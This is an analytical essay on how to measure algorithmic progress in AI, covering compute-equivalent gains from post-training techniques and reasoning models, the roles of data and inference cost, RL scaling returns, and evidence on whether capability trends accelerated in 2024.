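Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such techniques on the same scale as other progress. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to do as well without the technique. They took their data from published papers, usually one per technique, and ran no experiments of their own. Often they could only set a lower bound, by finding a small model with the technique that beat a much bigger one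 without it. Here are four of their estimates.

| Technique | Comparison | Gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) | GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, on language tests | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | PaLM models with 62 and 540 billion parameters, on math problems | About 9 | Up to 10 times higher |
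| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters, on math problems | Over 26 | 200 times higher |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | GPT-3 models of several sizes, by raters' preferences | Over 3,900 | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and any fine-tuning usually used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Several of these gains are as large as the transformer's, at least on the tests where each technique worked best.

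Multiplying the four gains in the table gives a factor of about 24 million, roughly a thousand times the gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for 2014 to 2023. That is absurd, and the calculation fails for several reasons.

Gains from different techniques can overlap. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples, which already provided some of the benefit of tuning. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are usually well below the product of the separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

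The gains also come from different tests, and a technique that helps on one may be useless on another. InstructGPT showed little or no improvement on many standard benchmarks. Its gain was measured by raters' preferences, which RLHF directly optimizes. The figure of 3,900 is the product of a 30-fold gain from instruction tuning and a 130-fold gain from RLHF. For the smallest InstructGPT, it implies a comparison with a GPT-3 of about five trillion parameters, which nobody trained.

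A technique can show a huge gain simply because extra compute hardly helps on the test. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text and had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Using a simple formula for how scores rise with compute, Davidson and colleagues put the combined gain at 1.2 million on one math benchmark and 6 on another. They considered some of these numbers implausible. If no model can do a task without the technique, as with many tasks for AI agents, the gain has no meaningful value.

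Some techniques that developers add after pre-training show up in a perplexity trend because they improve the prediction of text. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 43 on WikiText-103 for a system that looks up similar passages as it predicts. Instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting don't improve text prediction, so the trend leaves them out.

Nobody has turned these scattered gains into a yearly rate. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that developers publish too little about the compute they use in post-training, and that every existing estimate misses some of the progress there. His guess for all progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he admits the guess is somewhat arbitrary.

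### Better data: inside the trend, but mixed with algorithms

Better training data can lower perplexity, so the language-model trend includes its effect. But the regression can't separate that effect from the effect of better algorithms, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, because its formula includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. If developers replace junk web pages with well-written ones, a model can reach the same loss with fewer tokens, just as it would if a better algorithm let it learn more from the junk.

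Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explain most of what people have called algorithmic progress over the past three years or so. His main example is Qwen3, which he considers vastly better than Llama 2 despite a practically identical architecture and training setup. He credits its larger dataset and, above all, the synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions in it, which resemble what benchmarks test. He also points out that two data-labeling companies each had revenue of around $1 billion, and that most of it, as far as he can tell, came from big AI developers.

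The example is weaker than it looks because a larger dataset also takes more compute to train on, and the improvement from that extra compute comes from neither algorithms nor data quality. Millidge describes his case as "theoretically just vibes" and proposes to test it properly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. He also suspects that Llama 2 is better than Qwen3 at predicting obscure forum posts and spam. If he is right, perplexity on ordinary text would not reflect some of the data progress he has in mind.

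Comparing finished models rarely shows why one is more efficient than another. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter notes that Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter sees this as evidence of large gains without synthetic data or data contractors. Byrnes answers that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, though undisclosed methods could also explain the result. Under either explanation, the older model was more efficient, which fits poorly with any formula that ties efficiency to publication date.

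In September 2026, Patel and Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which describes an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. They took a representative public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They couldn't compare losses because the datasets differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, while switching recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Data therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

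The joint gain is smaller than the product of these two numbers, 12 and 3.7, which is about 44. Patel and Han estimate it at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They found that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact in their effect on test scores, but the compute gains clearly can't be multiplied here either.

The experiment also leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because its 2019 recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer. Including a tenfold gain for the transformer would raise the gain from the recipe to about 37-fold, well above the 12-fold gain from data, though a longer comparison would also have to include improvements in data before 2019. The result therefore supports the claim that data drove most pre-training progress after the transformer, at small scales, but not the claim that data drove most of the trend from 2012 to 2023.

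Patel and Han doubt that even the narrower result holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality than with many passes over a small, clean dataset. They also think the main value of better recipes was that they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

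Better data brought smaller gains in larger experiments. *DataComp-LM* (2024) used a trained filter to build a dataset from web text. A model trained on it scored 6.6 percentage points higher on MMLU than the previous best model with open data and used 40 percent less compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the paper claims a tenfold efficiency gain for this dataset, but that most of the older web datasets it compares are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. On a log scale, a factor of 3 is 11 percent of the 22,000-fold gain in the language-model trend, and a factor of 10 is 23 percent, about the same as the transformer's share in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

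These comparisons cover filtered web text, while Millidge's argument relies heavily on synthetic data and material written by experts. Ho thinks the strongest part of the case is synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a bigger one. His example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. But that figure omits the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. Ho also notes that some estimates meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress. Most likely, better data made up a modest part of the trend up to 2023 and a larger part of the progress since then.

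For reasoning models, the exclusion of post-training matters more than the split between data and algorithms. The transformer is in the language-model trend because it lowered perplexity. But developers train models to reason after pre-training, and the trend doesn't account for that kind of change, since it excludes even instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting. The transformer's inclusion therefore doesn't imply that the trend covers reasoning models, and a forecaster can add a separate allowance for them without double counting. Adding the same allowance to a trend in benchmark scores could double count, because those scores usually reflect whatever post-training the models received.

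## How large a gain reasoning models brought, measured in training compute

The best-known estimate is that an ordinary model would need about ten times as much training compute to match its reasoning version on tests of math and science. That estimate leaves out the compute used to answer questions, and reasoning models use far more of it than ordinary models do.

Developers make a reasoning model by training an ordinary one further. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions, and let it write out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning that led to a right answer. Epoch AI's newsletter explained in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for the final answer. R1 still learned to write long chains of reasoning that made its answers more accurate, whereas models like the original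 GPT-4 gained little from thinking for longer. By one estimate, R1's reinforcement learning cost only about $1 million, while leading developers often spend tens of millions of dollars on pre-training.

Many reasoning models have settings for how long they think before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is called o1-high when it runs on its high setting.

### From a test score to a compute-equivalent gain

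Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI made the tenfold estimate in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). Their main example is GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They assumed that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o, and calculated the gain in three steps:

1. They collected the pre-training compute and GPQA scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve through them.
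2. They found the point on the curve where an ordinary GPT model would score as well as o1-high.
3. They divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's training compute, which gave a gain of about 9.

Ho and Berg think o1 most likely took less than 20 percent more compute to train than GPT-4o. Adjusting for the full 20 percent would still leave a 7.5-fold gain.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how steeply accuracy rises with training compute. Suppose an ordinary model gets 50 percent of the questions right and its reasoning version gets 75 percent, so the odds of a right answer rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The gain is equivalent to 10 times the training compute if that much more compute would also triple the odds, but about 38 times if it would only double them.

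Ho and Berg's curve is probably too steep as a measure of compute's effect, because later GPT models also had better algorithms. Scaling up GPT-4o would then improve it more slowly than the curve implies, and the true gain would be larger than 9, as they acknowledge. But 9 could instead be too high if OpenAI improved o1 in ways unrelated to reasoning, or if test questions had leaked into the training data.

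They repeated the calculation for two sets of math problems, MATH level 5 and the harder OTIS Mock AIME, and for other versions of o1 and its successor o3. The o3 comparison is the least reliable, since OpenAI may have built o3 from a newer model, GPT-4.1. They had too few models or no compute figures for most other developers, but could make the comparison for Anthropic by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

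The estimated gains for both companies range from 1 to 100, centered on about 10. Much of this spread comes from the choice of test. With its longest thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH.

Nobody could carry out the training runs at the top of the range, because there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's. As with AlexNet, no older model of any practical size reaches the score, so the estimated gain depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

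### Comparison with the transformer

A tenfold gain is close to the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues first estimated for the transformer, and far below the 352-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and Berg think the gain from reasoning is plausibly larger than the transformer's, "at least on these benchmarks". Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists their article with a more cautious subtitle, which describes reasoning models as "as big of an improvement as the Transformer", again only on some benchmarks.

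The qualification matters because the transformer figures come from predicting ordinary text, while the reasoning figures come from three tests of math and science, where reinforcement learning helps most. Reasoning models might show no gain at all in predicting ordinary text, since fine-tuned models usually do this worse than the originals. The transformer could likewise be measured on the task where it helps most, translation, where the gain over an LSTM system was 61-fold.

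Across a wider set of tests, the gain from reasoning is uneven. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on the tests that Epoch AI runs or tracks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10 percent of the tests that had scores for both, but they scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, which also suit reinforcement learning, so the share of real work that gained nothing is probably higher than 10 percent.

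The two gains were also measured at different scales of training compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale, and the advantage of reasoning may too. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that he suspects training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

A controlled experiment supports him. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off, then fine-tuned smaller models on one set of answers or the other. When the prompts were math problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model did worse on every category of test after learning from the reasoned answers than from the plain ones, while a 14-billion-parameter model did 15 percentage points better on open-ended math. These models learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over exactly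 to models trained with reinforcement learning, but the gain from reasoning is unlikely to be a factor of 10 at every model size.

### The cost of longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off. Switching it on multiplies the output by a further factor of 10 to 20, and a measure of training compute doesn't include any of this extra output.

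Ho and Berg tried to separate the gain due to better training from the gain due to longer thinking. They divided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with extended thinking by its gain without it, and found that the two sources contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about 3.2.

But the version without extended thinking already wrote longer answers, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and extended it back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the two models' scores at that length is the benefit of training alone.

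| Test | Gain at the old answer length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

If a tenfold gain is split in these proportions on a logarithmic scale, training alone accounts for a factor of only 1.2 to 2.4. This conversion is rough because percentage points don't correspond neatly to amounts of compute, but it shows how much the estimate depends on letting the new model write more.

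The larger part of the gain in Ord's split needed both reinforcement learning and the extra tokens, because an ordinary model told to think 30 times as long would mostly have wasted them. Any division of credit between the two is therefore partly arbitrary. Another way to use extra compute is to give an ordinary model many attempts at each problem. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary models then do as well as their reasoning versions, or better, if one right answer is enough. A user still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

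*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) cites two older estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute achieves about as much as 100 times the training compute. At that rate, using 30 times as many tokens is equivalent to 30^(2/3), or about ten, times the training compute, which would account for all of Ho and Berg's central estimate. The close match is partly luck, since the rate comes from other techniques and one of the estimates comes from board games. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning let language models use more inference compute in place of training compute, as other AI systems already could.

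Whether reasoning saves compute overall depends on how often people use it. Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute on training a model and one on answering questions with it, roughly the balance that Epoch AI considers sensible. If every answer becomes 30 times as long, the total rises from 2 units to about 31. The alternative is to train a model with ten times the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model would have 3.2 times as many parameters, so each answer would take about 3.2 times as much compute, and the total would be about 13 units. Reasoning therefore uses less compute only if fewer than about two in five answers need the long version.

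### Fixing the budget or the score

A fairer comparison would include the cost of answering. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes two ways to do this. An evaluator can report either the score a model reaches at a high level of spending or the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. The first measure is hard to define if the score keeps rising with more spending, and the second has no finite value if the model can't reach the fixed score.

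The advantage of reasoning models shrinks or disappears on many tasks when ordinary models use the same amount of inference compute. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4 percent on open-ended math, ahead of the 53.6 percent of an ordinary model with 14 billion. At equal inference compute, though, the ordinary models were usually as good or better. Reasoning models did better only on open-ended tasks, and only from 7 billion parameters up. On one multiple-choice test about programming, a small reasoning model needed ten times the inference compute of a larger ordinary model with a similar score.

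Boizard and colleagues also report that ordinary tuning performs better at equal training compute, but they seem to count only the compute used for fine-tuning. They describe an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as needing one-fifth the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is unlikely to be true if pre-training is included. Their comparison is useful to someone tuning a downloaded model, but it doesn't contradict Ho and Berg.

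The gain from reasoning training also depends on the token budget. It is small at the length of an ordinary model's answers and large at 30 times that length, because the ordinary model can't use the extra tokens. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models also reach a point on each task beyond which more thinking adds almost nothing.

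Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, fixed the score instead. They took token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a test, so a reasoning model's long answers count against it. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where price is the cost of running the whole test, t is the date and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The last coefficient, β₂, shows how fast the price falls for models with the same score. For the main results, they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

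Falling prices can reflect competition and cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. They then adjusted for hardware costs falling 30 percent a year. The table shows the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

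| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

They conclude that algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given score about threefold a year. This result depends on including only the models that score best for their price. When every open-weight model is included, the yearly factor for GPQA is 0.85, which means no progress.

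The threefold yearly gain measured by price is almost the same as the long-run rate for pre-training, but much slower than the 16- to 60-fold a year that MIRI found. MIRI measured training compute over an overlapping period that also includes reasoning models. Part of the gap could be the cost of longer answers, which only the price measure includes. The two measures also use different tests and cover different models, so the size of that part is unknown.

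A price trend can't show the jump when a reasoning model first reaches a new score, because no earlier price exists for comparison. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest, which again suggests that prices fall fastest just after models first reach a score. Meanwhile, the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, as developers released bigger models that reasoned for longer.

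High initial prices do not necessarily last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to get the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

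If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a task that needs 30 times as much inference compute as an ordinary answer will cost what that answer costs now in about one and a half to two years. The savings may be smaller in practice than on benchmarks, because the cheaper models are often trained on the outputs of bigger ones, and models trained this way tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

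### Whether to count the gain as ordinary algorithmic progress

Reasoning is clearly algorithmic progress by the usual definition, because OpenAI used a new training method to reach much higher scores with little extra training compute. Long answers are no reason to exclude it, since Davidson and colleagues counted earlier techniques that also greatly increased the compute needed to produce answers. Epoch AI also argued in its newsletter in 2025 that reasoning models are continuous with past innovations. Its researchers had already identified five methods of trading off training compute against inference compute, including search and training a smaller model on more data.

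The opposing argument is that training compute stops being a good measure once developers can shift so much of the work to inference. In the earlier trends, a model that needed half the training compute usually cost no more to run, and often less. A reasoning model's tenfold gain comes with a 30-fold rise in the cost of each hard answer. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single figure for training compute combines: capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the output per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do. In his model of automated AI research, neither can replace the other. Reasoning models clearly brought new capability, but they often made AI less efficient at tasks that ordinary models could already do.

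Both arguments are right, but about different quantities. The tenfold gain belongs on a chart of the training compute needed for high scores in math and science, as long as the chart also shows how long the models reasoned before answering. The earlier language-model trend measures text prediction, where the gain could be close to zero, so reasoning models don't meet the fourth condition of the argument from precedent.

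### Newer models and the returns to more reinforcement learning

Ho and Berg's estimate covers only the first reasoning models. It was still the only one for reasoning in Ho's list of software progress estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Newer research focuses instead on how much a model improves as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that the returns follow an S-shaped curve:

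R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91 percent of the possible gain at ten times C_mid, and another tenfold increase in compute raises that to only 99 percent.

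A stronger starting model makes reinforcement learning more productive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a large mixture-of-experts model matched a smaller dense model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So no single multiplier describes the gain from reasoning training for every model.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs end long before scores approach their ceiling. In that range, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Both predict math scores reliably up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but are less reliable for coding and planning. A doubling is small compared with the tenfold increases developers have been making in this compute.

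Ord looked at much larger increases, using charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised o1's score on a math test from about 20 to 80 percent, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Combining this with the older exchange rate between inference and pre-training compute, Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute has about the same effect as a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would then be equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by about 2.2.

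The first tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute still brought large gains relative to the compute they added, because developers started with so little. The table compares how much each tenfold increase adds to total training compute with the gain it brings, measured in training compute, on Ord's figures.

| Reinforcement learning compute relative to pre-training | Growth in total training compute | Equivalent growth in pre-training compute |
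|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 | 2.2 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 | 2.2 |

The first step roughly doubles the efficiency of training, and the second adds about a fifth. The third brings a smaller gain than using the same compute for pre-training would. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 had already reached the 100 percent level in July 2025, and Ord thought in November that other leading developers were not far behind.

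Epoch AI replied that Ord had read these slopes from a handful of points, and that better algorithms can change them. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which used far less compute than o1 or o3, an improved method had more than twice the slope of an older one called GRPO. Doubling Ord's slope would cut the required 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold and make each tenfold step worth a factor of 4.6. That is still less than the 5.5-fold growth in training compute that the third step requires.

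Capabilities have kept rising since then. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in Ord's comparison, scores about 150 on Epoch AI's combined capability scale, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from more reinforcement learning.

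## Whether the trend changed in 2024

Developers have been releasing reasoning models for more than two years, long enough to check whether capabilities jumped just once, when these models arrived, or have also improved faster since.

### One line or two

A straight line through a series of scores has two adjustable numbers, its level and its slope, while two separate lines have four. Two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, even if the pace never changed, because the extra numbers let them follow random ups and downs. With only four scores, two lines would fit perfectly but be useless for forecasting.

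Researchers can guard against this by penalizing the more flexible model for each extra parameter. They can also fit both models to just the early scores and check which better predicts the later scores.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits trend lines to record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 models set a new record. The paper compares a straight line through these records with a line that bends once, using penalties for added complexity. The bend fits best at April 8, 2024, where the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

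| Fit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| A line with one bend | 43.6 | 47.0 |

AIC and BIC are scores that combine a fit's errors with a penalty for each number it estimates, and lower is better. With 17 records, each extra number adds 2 points to the AIC and about 2.8 to the BIC. The bent line has two more numbers than the straight line, the date of the bend and the second slope, but still scores lower on both. It also had the lower AIC in 90 percent of random resamples of the data and the lower BIC in about 80 percent.

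This is decent evidence against a single straight line, but the researchers didn't test a curve that steepens gradually. Such a curve would also fit the data better than a straight line, without any break in 2024.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a break with gradual acceleration, and judged the candidates by how well they predicted later scores. The study used four measures of capability:

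- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the time horizon calculated by METR, the evaluation organization
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of math problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve unusual classification problems

METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI used their logarithm.

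For the math index, the researchers had to compare models that had taken different tests. They assumed that

probability of a right answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As before, σ is the logistic function. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and one two units better has an 88 percent chance. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once gives every model an ability score, even if no two models answered quite the same questions.

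The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if BIC favors it | A possible change of pace at some date |
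| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite scores at date t₀ |

For the Capabilities Index, they first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on the later scores. They then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated this until no models were left to add. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

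They also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the result. One version included only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day. In one of these, they drew straight lines between records, because a company that spreads one improvement over several releases could otherwise seem to be improving faster.

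Across the Capabilities Index, time horizons and math, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For any one of these measures, though, several accelerating curves predicted about as well. The choice between them hardly affects forecasts over six months, but it matters a great deal over several years, because the separate trends imply a constant new pace while the accelerating curves keep getting steeper.

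WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

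The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three measures also cover many of the same models, so they aren't three independent confirmations of a speedup.

Epoch AI also warns against crediting reasoning alone. Within a few months, developers began using more inference compute, doing more reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning. Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can't separate the effects of these changes.

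### Did the break come before reasoning models?

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. An independent analyst who fitted a bent line to METR's time horizons found that the faster trend began around February or March 2024. When the analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of the data, the median start date was late April, and nearly all the dates fell before mid-May. Reasoning can't have caused the speedup, because the speedup began before the first reasoning model was released, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster line.

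The Capabilities Index seems to support this objection. Its trend bends in April 2024, and the 90 percent interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, ending more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. However, Epoch AI applied the same kind of fit to METR's data and dated the bend to October 2024, so the date depends heavily on the details of the analysis.

The method may also make the break look too early. The two segments of Epoch AI's bent line have to meet, so the line can't jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, the steeper segment would have to start earlier to reach the new level in time. An update that Epoch AI published in September 2026 gives a way to estimate the size of this effect, because it fits separate lines to reasoning models and ordinary ones. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the ordinary one on the day of o1-preview's release. Extended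 backward, the two lines meet in early February 2024. This suggests that a jump in September 2024 would make the bend appear several months early.

The earlier data also seem to contain a misleading date. They list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 in May 2024, the highest until the first reasoning models. The newer data list two versions of that model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from late September with 132.7. If the 132.3 score belongs to the September version, the earlier data dated it four months too early, which helped make the bend appear earlier.

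These problems weaken the objection, but ordinary models did start improving faster in mid-2024. In the newer data, the best ordinary model's score rose 3.8 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It then rose 7.6 points by GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the early rate is a rough estimate.

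METR's results are similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview in September. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without built-in reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October.

One commenter on the independent analysis suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on programming tasks before anyone used the technique to produce long chains of reasoning. That would explain why the model was unusually good at programming, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Ordinary models released after September may also have learned from the outputs of reasoning models. The analyst fitted separate lines to models with and without built-in reasoning. The result looked like good evidence that reasoning had contributed, but more reinforcement learning could have produced the same pattern. The break is better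 attributed to a change in how developers trained models during 2024, of which o1 was the most visible part.

### What newer models have added

The Capabilities Index now has enough data to separate a jump from a change in slope. In the September 2026 update, reasoning models gain 14 points a year, compared with 6 for ordinary models. The initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the ordinary pace.

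A jump alone can't explain the scores. If reasoning had brought only the jump, the best score would have reached about 150 by September 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month (Barry and Lee, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The reasoning line, which Epoch AI had fitted only to models released up to June, predicted 165.8.

In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 166, just behind the leaders, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to the data site Globaia. The line predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 164 to 174, so this could be an early sign of further acceleration. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaia's chart and 126 in Epoch AI's September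 data, so the newer scale is more stretched out, which may explain some of the apparent surge.

Time horizons also kept growing quickly. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Its researchers noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had only six data points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new estimates put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The post forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and can no longer grow as fast.

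Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the old pace, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, already described its author's recent forecasts as much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It therefore lacked hard enough tasks just when more data would have helped show whether the faster pace was continuing.

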